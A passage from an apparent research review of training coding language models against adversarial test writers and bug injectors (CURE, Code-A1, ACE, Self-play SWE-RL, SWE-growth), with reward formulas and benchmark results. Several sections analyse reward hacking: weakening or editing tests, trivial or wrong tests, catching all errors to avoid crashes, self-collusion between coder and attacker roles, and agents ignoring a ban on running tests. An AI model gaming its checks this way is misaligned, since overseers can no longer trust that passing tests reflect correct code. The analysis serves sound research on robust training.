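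Lin, Zhu and colleagues (*To Run or Not to Run*, 2026) went further and told agents not to run tests or project scripts at all. They used 200 issues, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from a related set called SWE-bench Lite. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 127 issues under the ban and 131 without it, while Codex with GPT-5.2 solved 147 under the ban and 148 without it. The ban lowered the solve rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points and cut Claude Code's token use by more than half.

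Agents sometimes ignored the ban, so the researchers repeated the experiment for Claude Code on Verified with the test commands blocked. It solved 63 of 100 issues, compared with 67 when it could run anything. In a sample this small, the difference could easily be chance, but it could also be a real loss of four points, about as large as the gain ExecCritic gets from its trained tester.

When the two commercial agents failed to solve an issue, their fix had still passed their own checks 81% to 100% of the time. An agent that misses the empty-list case while writing a fix will probably miss it again while testing. Lin and colleagues also found that these agents needed only one edit in 54% to 66% of cases, which leaves less for feedback to improve.

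Several differences help to reconcile these studies with the gains from ExecCritic and AdverMCTS.

Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's test files contained about 20 statements per issue that printed a value and only five that checked one. Printing values helps an agent understand the code, but doesn't necessarily mean the agent is trying to break its own fix.

The comparisons also measure different things. Lin and colleagues removed nearly all the feedback that comes from running code, including the project's existing tests. ExecCritic's coder works on a fix for up to 200 turns before the outside test runs, so ExecCritic's gains are in addition to any from the coder's own checks.

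Finally, AdverMCTS has many programs to choose from, while an agent that produces a single fix for a repository has only one. A small model working on contest problems often generates a correct program but fails to select it, so a test that separates the candidates can make a large difference.

A separate tester doesn't always help. The untrained Qwen attacker in ExecCritic worked in its own session and never saw the fix, yet it still made the results worse. Tao and colleagues varied the test writer but always kept the tester separate, so their experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from the separation.

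Telling today's coding agents to write more tests is unlikely to help much, but a separate attacker is worth trying if its tests usually fail on the old code and pass on a correct fix. The amount of test output also matters. In Lin and colleagues' study, a small open model did best when limited to one test run, partly because unlimited test output filled its context and it often submitted no fix.

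### What surviving an attack is worth

A program that survives an attack is more likely to be correct, but by how much? The answer follows from the same recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ as the precision formula. A correct program survives with probability $1-f$ and a faulty one with probability $1-r$. If $q$ is the probability that the program is correct before the attack, then

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{survives})}{P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{survives})} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{1-f}{1-r}.$$

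With the AdverMCTS rates, the last fraction is 0.839 / 0.433, or about 1.94. A program that is 60% likely to be correct has odds of 1.5 to 1. Surviving raises them to 2.9 to 1, or a probability of about 74%.

If the program also passes a second attack that is independent of the first, the odds that it is correct rise to 5.6 to 1, or 85%. If the second attack repeats the first, the program passes again and the probability stays at 74%. A second attack by the same model will usually fall in between. Suppose it catches only 20% of the faulty programs that survived the first attack and wrongly fails 5% of the correct ones. Passing it then multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.80, which raises the probability to only 78%.

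A builder can run both attacks on programs known to be correct or faulty, then measure the second attack's rates using only the programs that survived the first. Changing the model, the testing method or the oracle should help more than running the same attacker again.

Even if two attacks with these rates are independent, only 70% of correct programs would survive both, along with 19% of faulty ones. That may be acceptable in a selection loop with plenty of correct candidates, but a repair loop would send many correct programs back for unnecessary edits.

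Failing an attack is stronger evidence than surviving one, because it divides the odds of correctness by about 3.5. But the program that was 60% likely to be correct before the attack is still about 30% likely to be correct after failing it. If the coder rewrites every program that fails, nearly a third of its rewrites will start from correct code.

The calculation applies to programs written before the attack. Once a coder has edited a program to pass a particular test, passing that test is much weaker evidence, because the edit may handle only that input. The system should then attack the new version with tests that the coder hasn't seen.

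### Objecting to tests and keeping old failures

A coder needs a way to reject a bad test, but it shouldn't be able to edit the test, since weakening a check is often easier than fixing a bug. In ExecCritic, the coder can submit a fix despite a failing test, and during training any fix that altered the tests earned no reward. Other systems, including TDD-Agent, revise their tests during repair. That can correct a mistaken test, but it also changes the standard the code has to meet.

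A practical compromise is to send the objection to a fresh session that sees the specification and the test but not the coder's program. The coder should quote the line of the specification that the test contradicts. If the objection succeeds, the system should remove the test and recalculate every score that depended on it. Hiding the test's source, as ExecCritic does, makes it harder for the coder to write code that merely satisfies the test, but also harder to write a good objection. The coder could usually judge whether the test is fair from its input and expected output.

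The system should also keep every test that has exposed a real bug and rerun it after each edit. Without the [0, 0, 0] test, the three-sum repair that keeps two copies of each number would appear correct. AdverMCTS keeps its accepted tests for the whole search, and Li and colleagues got worse results when new programs could enter the pool without passing those tests.

However, a wrong test in such a collection keeps counting against correct programs. If one test in five is wrong, as on TACO, a collection of ten will usually contain at least one wrong test. AdverMCTS limits the harm because its final ranking also includes the programs it kept out of the pool, so a correct program that fails one wrong test can still rank first.

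## Training a coder and an attacker against each other

Tao and colleagues trained ExecCritic's tester separately from its coder, so neither model learned from the other's attempts. In several other systems, the attacker learns from programs that a coder has just written, and in some, the coder also learns from the attacker's tests. When both learn, a better coder should force the attacker to find harder inputs, which should give the coder more to learn from.

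These systems mostly use reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model writes several programs, and a script runs them on a set of tests. Each program gets a number called a reward, such as the share of tests it passes. The training step then adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write programs like the high-scoring ones. A common version, called GRPO, compares each answer only with the others in its group:

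$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and a positive $A_i$ makes that answer more likely. If the programs all pass every test or all fail every test, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the tests miss a bug, training reinforces the faulty programs along with the correct ones.

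### What to reward the attacker for

If the attacker earns a point whenever a program fails its test, the easiest strategy is to write a wrong test, such as one that expects the triplet [-2, 1, 2] from three-sum, because every program will fail it. If the attacker instead earns a point whenever its expected output is correct, it can submit the same easy test, such as `three_sum([0, 0, 0])`, every time. Liang and colleagues saw a milder version of the second problem when a model trained with no reward for exposing bugs chose easier inputs.

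Exposing bugs and predicting correct outputs conflict even when the attacker is rewarded for both, because the inputs that expose bugs tend to have outputs that are hard to predict. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) measured this in *ATGEN* by training the same attacker with three different rewards and checking its predicted outputs against a reference solution.

| What the reward counted | Expected output correct | Input exposes the bug | Both |
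|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs, plus inputs that expose the bug whatever output the attacker predicts | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
| Only correct tests that expose the bug | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| All the reward components together | 65.6% | 47.1% | 30.3% |

The share of usable tests stayed near 30% regardless of the reward. But if a reference solution will be available when the attacker is used, the attacker doesn't need to predict outputs, and the first version is the better choice because its inputs expose the bug 63% of the time. A builder should therefore decide where the expected outputs will come from before designing the reward.

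### CURE: one model in both roles

In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) derived a reward from the tests' intended use. Their system, CURE, uses one model as both coder and attacker. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the system runs every program on every test. After training, the system submits the program that passes the most tests, so a good test is one that helps a correct program outscore a wrong one.

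Take one correct program and one wrong program. Let $p_u$ be the probability that a generated test is correct, $p_{01}$ the probability that the wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the probability that it passes a wrong test. The derivation assumes that the correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. A test then adds one to the correct program's lead with probability $p_u(1-p_{01})$ and takes one away with probability $(1-p_u)p_{00}$. Otherwise it changes nothing. The average change per test is

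$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}.$$

If $\mu$ is positive and the tests are independent, the correct program gets the higher score from $m$ tests with probability at least $1 - e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$. If $\mu$ is negative, adding tests makes the choice worse. An impossible test does no harm here, because the wrong program fails it too.

CURE estimates $\mu$ for each test from the programs it has just run. It has no reference solution, so it counts a program as correct if it passes all the tests that came with the problem. If every correct program passes a generated test, that test earns one point for each wrong program that fails it. Otherwise, the test loses one point for each wrong program that passes it. (The formula as printed could never give a positive reward, because it multiplies over all the programs instead of only the correct ones, but the paper's explanation matches the rule given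 here.)

Suppose ten of the 16 three-sum programs are correct and six return duplicate triplets. Four possible tests would earn the following:

| Input | Expected triplets | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1] | [-2, 1, 1] once | +6 |
| [0, 0, 0] | [0, 0, 0] once | 0 |
| [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1] | [-2, 1, 2] | 0 |
| [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1] | [-2, 1, 1] twice | -6 |

The trivial test and the impossible test both get zero reward, and the test that would put the bug back in gets the largest penalty. But these rewards depend on the tests that came with the problem. If those tests miss the duplicate bug, all 16 programs count as correct and all four generated tests get zero reward. CURE can therefore reward the attacker only for exposing programs that the existing tests already reject.

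The coder's reward also comes only from the existing tests. Weak generated tests therefore can't inflate the reward, but the coder doesn't benefit directly when the attacker finds a new kind of bug.

The researchers trained general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 4,500 contest problems. On average across five benchmarks, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 percentage points and the share of problems solved with a single program rose by 5.3. When the model used 16 of its own tests to choose among 16 programs, the share of problems solved rose by 9.0 points.

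After training, 82% of the 14B model's tests for Codeforces problems were correct, up from 21%, although it could solve only 12% of the problems when it wrote one program for each. This is possible because the model picks its own test inputs, and the prompt tells it to start with one it can reliably handle. The 82% therefore doesn't mean that it can predict the answer for an arbitrary input.

CURE's derived reward also beat a simpler one that gave a point to any test passed by all the correct programs. After 100 training steps with the simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of wrong ones. With CURE's reward, the figures were 36.5% and 9.1%. If 70% of the tests were correct in both cases, $\mu$ would be about 0.36 with the simpler reward and 0.42 with CURE's. It would then take about a third more tests to get the same guarantee with the simpler reward.

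Wang and colleagues also trained a 14B coder using tests from a trained 4B model as the only reward, and the coder improved about as much as it did with the dataset's own tests. Training the coder this way needed no trusted tests, but the 4B model had already learned from them.

### Code-A1: two models and a reference solution

Code-A1 comes from a different team, the Wang and colleagues whose attacker caught the duplicate bug in three-sum. It uses separate models for the coder and the attacker, both starting from the same version of Qwen2.5-Coder. One training step works as follows for each problem:

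1. The coder writes eight programs.
2. For each program, the attacker reads the problem and the code and writes eight suites of five tests.
3. The system runs the test inputs on a reference solution. It discards inputs that make the reference crash or that repeat another input in the suite. If an expected output is wrong, the system replaces it with the reference's output and keeps the test, but the mistake still counts against the attacker.
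4. The system runs the program on the remaining tests and on tests from the Mistake Book, a store of tests that earlier programs for the same problem failed.
5. It calculates the rewards and updates both models. The attacker learns only from the eight suites whose rewards varied most, all written against the same program.

Replacing the outputs in step 3 protects the coder from the attacker's miscalculations. But the system checks for exact equality, so a correct three-sum program that returns its triplets in a different order from the reference still loses reward.

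The Mistake Book keeps a count for each test, which goes up when a program fails the test and down when a program passes. A test is removed when its count reaches zero. Training went through the problems only three times, so the Mistake Book could be used at most twice for each problem.

#### The two rewards

The coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on old failures and new tests:

$$R_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{Pass}_{\text{hist}} + \text{Pass}_{\text{new}}\right).$$

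The attacker's reward combines validity with difficulty:

$$R_T = \alpha\,\text{Valid} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{Pass}_{\text{hist}} - \text{Pass}_{\text{new}} + 1\right).$$

$\text{Valid}$ is the share of the attacker's tests that pass every check in step 3, including the check on the expected output. $\text{Pass}_{\text{new}}$ is the program's pass rate on the new tests, and $\text{Pass}_{\text{hist}}$ is its pass rate on the stored ones. If no tests are stored for the problem, the coder's reward is $\text{Pass}_{\text{new}}$ and the difficulty part of the attacker's reward is $1-\text{Pass}_{\text{new}}$.

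Take $\alpha = 0.5$ and a program that passes 60% of the stored tests. A suite with $\text{Valid} = 0.8$ and $\text{Pass}_{\text{new}} = 0.4$ earns

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 - 0.4 + 1) = 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70.$$

A trivial suite, with both values at 1.0, scores $0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65$, slightly less than the harder suite. With one more wrong prediction among its five tests, the harder suite would score 0.60, less than the trivial one.

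By the same arithmetic, if the attacker replaces one easy, correct test with an input that breaks the program, $\text{Pass}_{\text{new}}$ falls by 0.2, which adds 0.05 to the reward. A wrong prediction for the new input lowers the reward by 0.10, so on average the attack raises the reward only if the attacker predicts the output correctly more than half the time. When the store is empty, breaking the program adds 0.10 instead, so even a wrong prediction leaves the reward no lower than before.

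The value of $\text{Pass}_{\text{hist}}$ does not affect what the attacker learns, because the update compares suites written against the same program and $\text{Pass}_{\text{hist}}$ is the same for all of them. The store affects the attacker's reward only by halving the weight on difficulty.

The value of $\alpha$ matters more. In experiments with the 1.5B models, an attacker with $\alpha = 0$ trained erratically and found hard tests mostly by chance. An attacker with $\alpha = 1$ converged on trivial tests that did little to improve the coder.

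#### What the coder gained

Wang and colleagues trained the models on 9,688 problems and averaged the coder's scores on three benchmarks of Python functions.

| Coder size | Untrained | Trained on the dataset's tests | One model in both roles | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3B | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7B | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 came first at every size, but its lead over the dataset's tests was only 0.35 points at 7B. The results don't show how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training, so a lead that small could be chance. (The paper describes the dataset's tests as written by humans. The problems come from KodCode, which calls itself a synthetic dataset, so people may not have written all of them.)

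The researchers also tested the system with parts removed, using the 1.5B model. The attacker's score in the last column is its test accuracy multiplied by its mutation score.

| Version | Coder on HumanEval+ | Coder's average | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.69 | 56.95 | 7.14 |
| Attacker can't see the code | 68.66 | 55.00 | 5.59 |
| Attacker doesn't predict outputs | 70.69 | 56.59 | 2.43 |
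| No Mistake Book | 69.66 | 55.78 | 6.99 |

Hiding the code from the attacker during training lowered the coder's average score across the three benchmarks by about two points. This result doesn't measure how hiding the code affects a single attack. Most of the loss was on HumanEval+, while the MBPP+ score fell by only 0.3 points.

Removing the Mistake Book hurt the coder and barely affected the attacker, as the cancellation above would suggest. Removing the predictions barely affected the coder, because the reference supplied the outputs anyway, but the attacker could no longer write complete tests.

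In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had the trained attacker write a fixed set of tests, then used those tests to train a new 1.5B coder. The new coder averaged 56.75, only 0.2 points below the coder trained alongside the attacker. A builder who has a good attacker could therefore reuse its tests instead of running two models throughout training.

#### What the attacker learned

The attacker improves in the three-sum example. The faulty function passes all eight tests the attacker wrote before training. All eight tests it wrote after training have correct expected outputs, and six expose the duplicate. But three of the six use almost the same list: [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], [-4, 2, 2, 2, 2] and [-6, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3]. The system rejects only exact repeats, so an attacker can earn more reward by reusing a successful attack with different numbers.

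Results across a whole benchmark were much weaker. After training, 36.79% of the tests from Code-A1's 7B attacker were correct, up from 27.71%. Unchecked, nearly two thirds of its tests would be useless or cause false alarms. It also wasn't clearly better at finding faults than the attacker from the one-model version. With five attempts, its mutation score was 53.14, compared with 55.57 for the one-model version.

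Code-A1's 3B model scored higher than CURE's 7B model on both code and tests. However, Code-A1 started from models specialised for code and CURE from general ones, so the comparison doesn't show which training method is better. CURE's 4B model, which started from a reasoning model, beat all three Code-A1 attackers at writing tests.

### Does one model collude with itself?

Wang and colleagues use two models mainly to prevent collusion. If one model fills both roles and can read the code, an easy test lowers its reward as the attacker but raises its reward as the coder. In the worked example, the attacker earns 0.70 from the harder suite and 0.65 from the trivial one, so a separate attacker would choose the harder suite. The coder earns $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.50$ from the harder suite and 0.80 from the trivial one. A model that collected both rewards would therefore choose the trivial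 suite, for a total of 1.45 instead of 1.20.

Adjusting $\alpha$ doesn't solve this. When $\text{Pass}_{\text{new}}$ rises by $x$, the coder's reward rises by $x/2$ and the attacker's falls by $(1-\alpha)x/2$, so their total reward rises for any $\alpha$ above zero.

To prevent this, their one-model version hides the code from the attacker. But the researchers didn't train a one-model version that could see the code, so their results don't show that collusion would happen. The sum above probably overstates the incentive to collude, because GRPO rewards each output separately and a trivial test suite doesn't directly earn the coder's reward. A coder could still learn to influence the attacker indirectly, for instance by adding comments that suggest easy inputs. This could also happen with two models, though an attacker that followed the comments would lose reward.

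Another solution, also used in CURE, is to stop the generated tests from affecting the coder's reward. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system called Test Cases Scaling. One model writes programs and then reads them to write tests. Only the dataset's tests determine its reward for coding, so it can't increase that reward by generating easy tests.

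Training a model to attack can still improve its coding. At 1.5B parameters, the jointly trained model wrote better programs than one trained on coding alone for the same number of steps. Practice at finding bugs may have helped it avoid them, although none of the tests it wrote counted towards its coding reward.

### Keeping the tests hard

Test Cases Scaling trains a model to write valid tests first, then difficult ones. In the first stage, a test earns one point if its expected output matches the reference solution and it isn't copied from the problem statement. In the second stage, the test must also break a wrong program that the model wrote recently. Training switches to the second stage when about 75% of the tests are correct, which took 200 steps for the 1.5B model and 40 for the 7B model.

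The first stage is necessary because a weak model almost never writes a correct test that also exposes a bug. When Xu and colleagues began with the second reward, the model received almost no reward for many steps. If every test in a group receives zero reward, GRPO has no differences to learn from.

Before training, the 1.5B model solved 5.6% of the problems in the TACO benchmark with one program, and using its own tests to choose among 16 programs raised this only to 5.8%. After training, it solved 12.3% with one program and 20.5% when it used its tests to choose. The 7B model went from 14.4% to 24.1% with one program, and reached 35.4% when it used its own tests to choose.

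Like CURE, the paper gives a guarantee for selection. Let $e$ be the share of tests that wrongly fail the reference solution, and $d$ the share that are correct and expose a given wrong program, taking whichever wrong program is hardest to expose. With $N$ programs and $K$ independent tests, the chance of choosing a wrong program is at most

$$(N-1)\,e^{-K(d-e)^2/2},$$

provided that $d$ is larger than $e$ and at least one program is correct. With 16 programs and 16 tests, this is below 1 only if $d - e$ is more than about 0.58. The formula shows which rates to improve, but at that size it guarantees very little.

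#### Finding programs that survive the current test

ATGEN gives its attacker new targets during training. When the attacker writes a test, GPT-4o-mini writes several new programs for the same problem. The system looks for one that passes the attacker's test but fails the human-written suite, and uses it as the next target. The attacker's reward depends on a reference solution, which checks the test's expected output.

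Li and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini only the problem and keep the mistakes it makes. They considered asking it for deliberately faulty code, but worried that planted bugs would look different from natural ones. Systems that train by bug injection use planted bugs.

When a 7B attacker was trained against a coder that was also learning, 37.0% of its tests were correct and exposed the bug. The figure was 34.0% when the same training used a fixed set of faulty programs, and 14.4% for the untrained model. Most of the gain therefore came from reinforcement learning, and training the coder at the same time added three points.

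The gain may have been small partly because suitable programs were hard to find. With up to ten attempts for each target, only 17% of the programs in training were adversarial. Thirty attempts raised the share to 24%. More attempts also improved the inputs slightly but lowered the accuracy of the expected outputs from 74% to 71%, the same trade-off as before.

#### Building a harder set of tests in advance

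Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveCoder*, strengthen a dataset before training begins. For each problem, eight open models write eight programs each. A language model then writes tests in rounds, using the results of running those 64 programs:

- To find new weaknesses, it sees the two best programs and three that behave very differently from one another.
- To separate programs that look alike, it sees five with similar results and must write tests that some of them pass and others fail.

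After three rounds, the average number of tests per problem rose from 11 to 35, and the share of programs that passed every test fell from 43.8% to 31.2%. A 4B Qwen model trained on the resulting data gained an average of 4.2 points on four coding benchmarks.

Wrong tests could also have caused the fall from 43.8% to 31.2%, so it doesn't prove that the tests got better. EvolveCoder drops any test that fewer than 10% of the programs pass, assuming it is probably wrong, so with 64 programs a test needs seven passes to be kept. Seven programs could easily share a misreading and give the same wrong answer, which would keep a wrong test in the set. On a very hard problem, only five programs might pass a correct test, and the filter would drop it. Agreement was already a poor guide in AdverMCTS, which also chose inputs because programs disagreed about them. The gain in training suggests that enough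 of EvolveCoder's tests are right to be useful, but it doesn't show how many are wrong.

### Can crashes replace expected outputs?

*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) avoids predicting outputs. One model writes 16 programs and 16 test inputs for each problem, and the system records only whether each program finishes normally. An input counts as good if at least one program finishes and at least one crashes or runs out of time, and as bad if every program finishes. The system discards inputs on which every program fails, because they are probably invalid.

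The attacker then learns through KTO, a method that makes the good inputs more likely and the bad ones less likely. The coder learns by imitating selected programs.

This assumes that a crash reveals a bug. The three-sum function shows two ways in which that can go wrong.

First, the faulty function never crashes. On [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], it returns the duplicate and finishes normally, as correct programs do. If all 16 programs finish, ACE counts this input as bad, even though it is the best one for exposing the bug, and training makes the attacker less likely to choose it. This matters outside contests too, since most of the new bugs LogicHunter found caused no unexpected error.

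Second, a correct program may crash on a forbidden input, such as the two-number list [-1, 1]. If some programs crash on it and others finish, ACE counts it as a good input. The paper says that the system removes inputs that violate the specification, but it doesn't explain how. Discarding inputs on which every program fails won't remove such an input.

A coder can also avoid crashes without fixing anything, by catching every error and returning an empty list. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their main protection is the dataset's own tests. The coder can learn only from programs that pass at least 80% of these tests and finish normally on at least 30% of the attacker's inputs. A program can therefore qualify even if it fails one test in five and crashes on most of the attacker's inputs.

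ACE nevertheless improved its coder, a 4B Qwen model, from 41.7% to 46.7% on CodeContests and from 32.4% to 37.5% on LiveCodeBench. Replacing the trained attacker with a random generator lowered the coder's CodeContests score by about four points, so the trained attacker's inputs apparently carried some useful information. Crashes and timeouts are real faults in contest programs, and an attacker can find them without knowing the correct outputs.

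The comparison with CURE is harder to trust. On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 24.1% in ACE's results and 66.3% in CURE's. A difference that large probably comes from the prompts or the way the researchers ran the programs. If the format caused many of the untrained model's failures in ACE's results, some of ACE's improvement on MBPP may come from learning the format. The ACE paper also gives two scores for the full 4B system on CodeContests, 46.7% in the main results and 34.8% in the experiment that removes parts of it.

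### Trusted answers, small models and short functions

The six systems get their correct answers from different places, but only EvolveCoder strengthens its tests without a trusted program or trusted tests.

| System | What decides correctness | What keeps the tests hard | What trains the coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | The dataset's tests | A reward for each wrong program that fails | The dataset's tests |
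| Code-A1 | A reference solution | A reward for a lower pass rate on code the attacker can read | New tests and past failures |
| ATGEN | A reference solution and human-written tests | New faulty programs that pass the attacker's test | Nothing, since only the attacker learns |
| ACE | The dataset's tests for programs, and no expected outputs for attacks | A preference for inputs on which some programs crash | Programs that do well on both kinds of test |
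| Test Cases Scaling | A reference solution | A second stage that requires breaking a recent wrong program | The dataset's tests |
| EvolveCoder | The share of 64 programs that pass | Several rounds of new tests | The finished set of tests |

CURE and ACE need no correct code, as both papers say, but someone still has to supply tests good enough to separate right programs from wrong ones. Most ordinary software has neither a reference solution nor such a complete set of tests, so a team couldn't simply apply these methods to its own code.

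The models are also small, the largest being CURE's at 14B, and Code-A1's lead over ordinary training had nearly disappeared at 7B. A stronger coder makes fewer mistakes, so the attacker gets fewer faulty programs to practise on. ATGEN already struggled to find suitable faulty programs from GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. A stronger coder's remaining bugs might be more useful to learn from, but none of the six experiments tests that.

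Nearly all the training problems ask for a short program with a precise specification. Code-A1 accepts only tests that call a Python function and check its result, which excludes programs that keep state between calls or read from files. Test Cases Scaling generates only one test at a time. Xu and colleagues wanted to generate several, but expected the model to exploit any simple reward, such as the number of correct tests.

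Running the tests could take too long on larger programs. Code-A1 uses 256 problems in each training step, and for each problem it can run eight programs on eight suites of five tests. That makes about 82,000 test runs per step, not counting the reference solution or the stored failures. This is practical when a function finishes in milliseconds. If each test took ten seconds to set up and run, a single machine running one test at a time would need more than nine days for each step, and Code-A1 trained for 111 steps.

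## Self-play with injected bugs in whole repositories

Reversing the roles can reduce both the need for trusted answers and the shortage of faulty programs. The adversary, now called the injector, breaks working code and selects tests that fail as a result. A second agent, the solver, then has to repair the code until those tests pass.

Nobody has to write the correct answer, because the undamaged code already passes those tests. An attacker that writes only tests can earn reward by expecting the wrong output, but here a script would reject a wrong test because it would fail on the original code. Like any old version, though, the original code may already contain a bug. If a test enforces that bug, the solver has to put it back.

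### How Self-play SWE-RL sets a task

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, December 2025) applied this idea to whole repositories. One model plays both roles under different prompts. It receives a repository with its dependencies installed and has to work out how to run the tests.

Suppose the repository contains the repaired three-sum function. The injector explores the project and submits five files:

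- The bug patch lists its changes to the code, such as deleting the lines that skip equal values.
- The test-weakening patch deletes or loosens tests that would catch the bug, such as the one on [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1].
- The test script runs the tests that the injector has chosen.
- The list of test files names the files that the system will restore before scoring a repair, so that the solver can't pass by editing the tests.
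- The parser is a short program that turns the test output into a pass or fail for each test.

The system applies both patches and erases the project's version history so that the solver can't look up the original code there. It then shows the solver the test-weakening patch in reverse, which serves as an instruction to make the tests it restores pass. The solver earns 1 if all the chosen tests pass after its repair and -1 otherwise.

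Wei and colleagues also tried having the model describe each bug in English. The descriptions tended to copy the tests or make no sense. They attribute this partly to the limited language ability of their 32B model.

### Which bugs are admissible

Before the solver sees a bug, the system runs these checks:

1. Every listed test file exists in the original repository, and the list includes every file that the test-weakening patch touches.
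2. The parser reliably produces a result for each test.
3. Enough tests pass on the original code.
4. The bug patch changes at least a set number of code files.
5. Enough of the passing tests fail once the bug is in place.
6. Some of the failing tests pass again after the test-weakening patch, which shows that the patch hides at least part of the bug.
7. Each changed file contributes to the bug. The system restores one file at a time and checks that at least one failing test then passes.

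Wei and colleagues call the last check inverse mutation testing because it reverses mutation testing by using tests to evaluate the injected faults. It rejects bugs padded with changes to irrelevant files. It can also reject a real bug when damage in each of two files breaks the same tests, because restoring either file alone leaves those tests failing. Because the check restores whole files, it can miss further damage that no test detects in a file that contributes to the bug.

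### The injector's reward

The solver tries each admissible bug several times, for example eight. If $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the injector's reward is

$$r_{\text{inject}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails a check,} \\ -\alpha & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1, \\ 1-(1+\alpha)s & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.8$. A bug that the solver fixes in two of eight attempts earns $1 - 1.8 \times 0.25 = 0.55$. One that it fixes seven times earns -0.575, and one that it never fixes earns -0.8.

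A single success in eight earns the most, 0.775, but aiming for it is risky. If the solver has a one-in-eight chance on each attempt, all eight fail about 34% of the time. For a bug that the solver fixes with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$1-(1+\alpha)\left[p+(1-p)^8\right],$$

which is highest at about $p = 0.26$. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2.

#### Reusing failed repairs

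A failed repair can become a new task. Suppose the solver tries to remove the duplicates by keeping at most two copies of each number, and the test on [0, 0, 0] fails. The system applies this faulty repair on top of the original bug and gives the result to the solver to fix in a fresh attempt. Wei and colleagues call this a higher-order bug. They stop at the second order because later bugs are more likely to overlap with existing ones.

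The reuse is meant to add variety, since repairing a deletion mostly means writing the missing code again. The solver's mistakes are also accidental, like most programmers' mistakes. But the experiments don't measure how much higher-order bugs contribute to the results.

### What self-play gained

Wei and colleagues started from a 32B version of Code World Model, Meta's open coding model, saved before its reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Both benchmarks describe bugs in English, and the model never saw such descriptions during self-play, so what it learned carried over to a different kind of task.

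For comparison, they trained the same model on human-written issues and tests, using the same repositories and settings. The self-play model scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. The typical error in comparing two scores on SWE-bench Verified is about two points, so a small lead at any one moment could be noise, but the gain over the starting model is much too large for that.

They also trained a solver only on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, and it did worse than full self-play. A model trained only to inject bugs got worse at repair. The researchers think full self-play works better because it keeps supplying new kinds of tasks and because injecting bugs is itself useful practice.

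However, the difficulty reward had almost no effect. A version that gave the injector 1 for any admissible bug and -1 for any other did nearly as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that the injector can learn too little about what made a bug hard from one noisy success rate. The benefit therefore seems to come more from fresh bugs and from training both roles together than from the injector learning to create bugs near the limit of what the solver can fix.

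The injector's prompt made a clearer difference. When told only to introduce bugs, the model mostly made superficial one-line changes, such as turning `var = 0` into `var = 1`. Telling it to remove large pieces of code worked better. The best version alternated between removing code and undoing changes from the project's history, such as old bug fixes.

Two other groups have since run Self-play SWE-RL as a baseline and found smaller gains. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used a 9B model and 36,000 generated tasks for each method. Its results imply that Self-play SWE-RL gained 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, while the paper's own method, which builds tasks around weaknesses found in the solver's earlier attempts, gained 7.8. In the SWE-growth experiments, Self-play SWE-RL gained only 1.4 points on SWE-bench Pro. Neither group closely replicated the original run, which used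 512 GPUs and about 2.5 billion tokens. Even with those resources, the original researchers could not take it further because training became unstable and ended in gibberish.

### SWE-growth: a teacher attempts the same repair

A bug that the solver never fixes might be impossible, or it might be just out of reach. Self-play SWE-RL penalises the injector equally in both cases. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, use a second model to tell them apart. (This is a different team from the Liang and colleagues who studied tests written by Qwen3.5-9B.)

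In a preliminary study, a solver tried to fix 63 injected bugs, four times each. It never fixed 47 of them and always fixed three. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt at a bug has the same result, so only the other 13 bugs were useful. A frozen teacher, a model that doesn't change during training, fixed 17 of the 47 at least once.

SWE-growth, from November 2026, turns this into a training loop:

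1. The injector damages a repository in which developers have already fixed a known issue. The tests come with the issue, so the injector doesn't choose them.
2. A script checks that the clean code passes the target tests, that the patch applies and stays within set limits, and that the target tests then fail while the other designated tests still pass.
3. The solver makes four attempts. Unless all of them succeed, the teacher also makes four.
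4. If the solver never succeeds and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the solver learns by imitating the teacher's successful repairs.
5. The solver tries the selected bugs again. If it now succeeds only sometimes, and less often than the teacher, the bug goes into reinforcement learning.

The injector receives a reward of 1 if its bug is used in step 4 or 5, and 0 if the bug is valid but unused. The reward is -1 for a patch that wrecks the repository and -0.4 for a lesser invalid patch. A bug that the solver fails to fix in all four attempts but the teacher fixes in three receives the full reward of 1, whereas Self-play SWE-RL would have given it -0.8.

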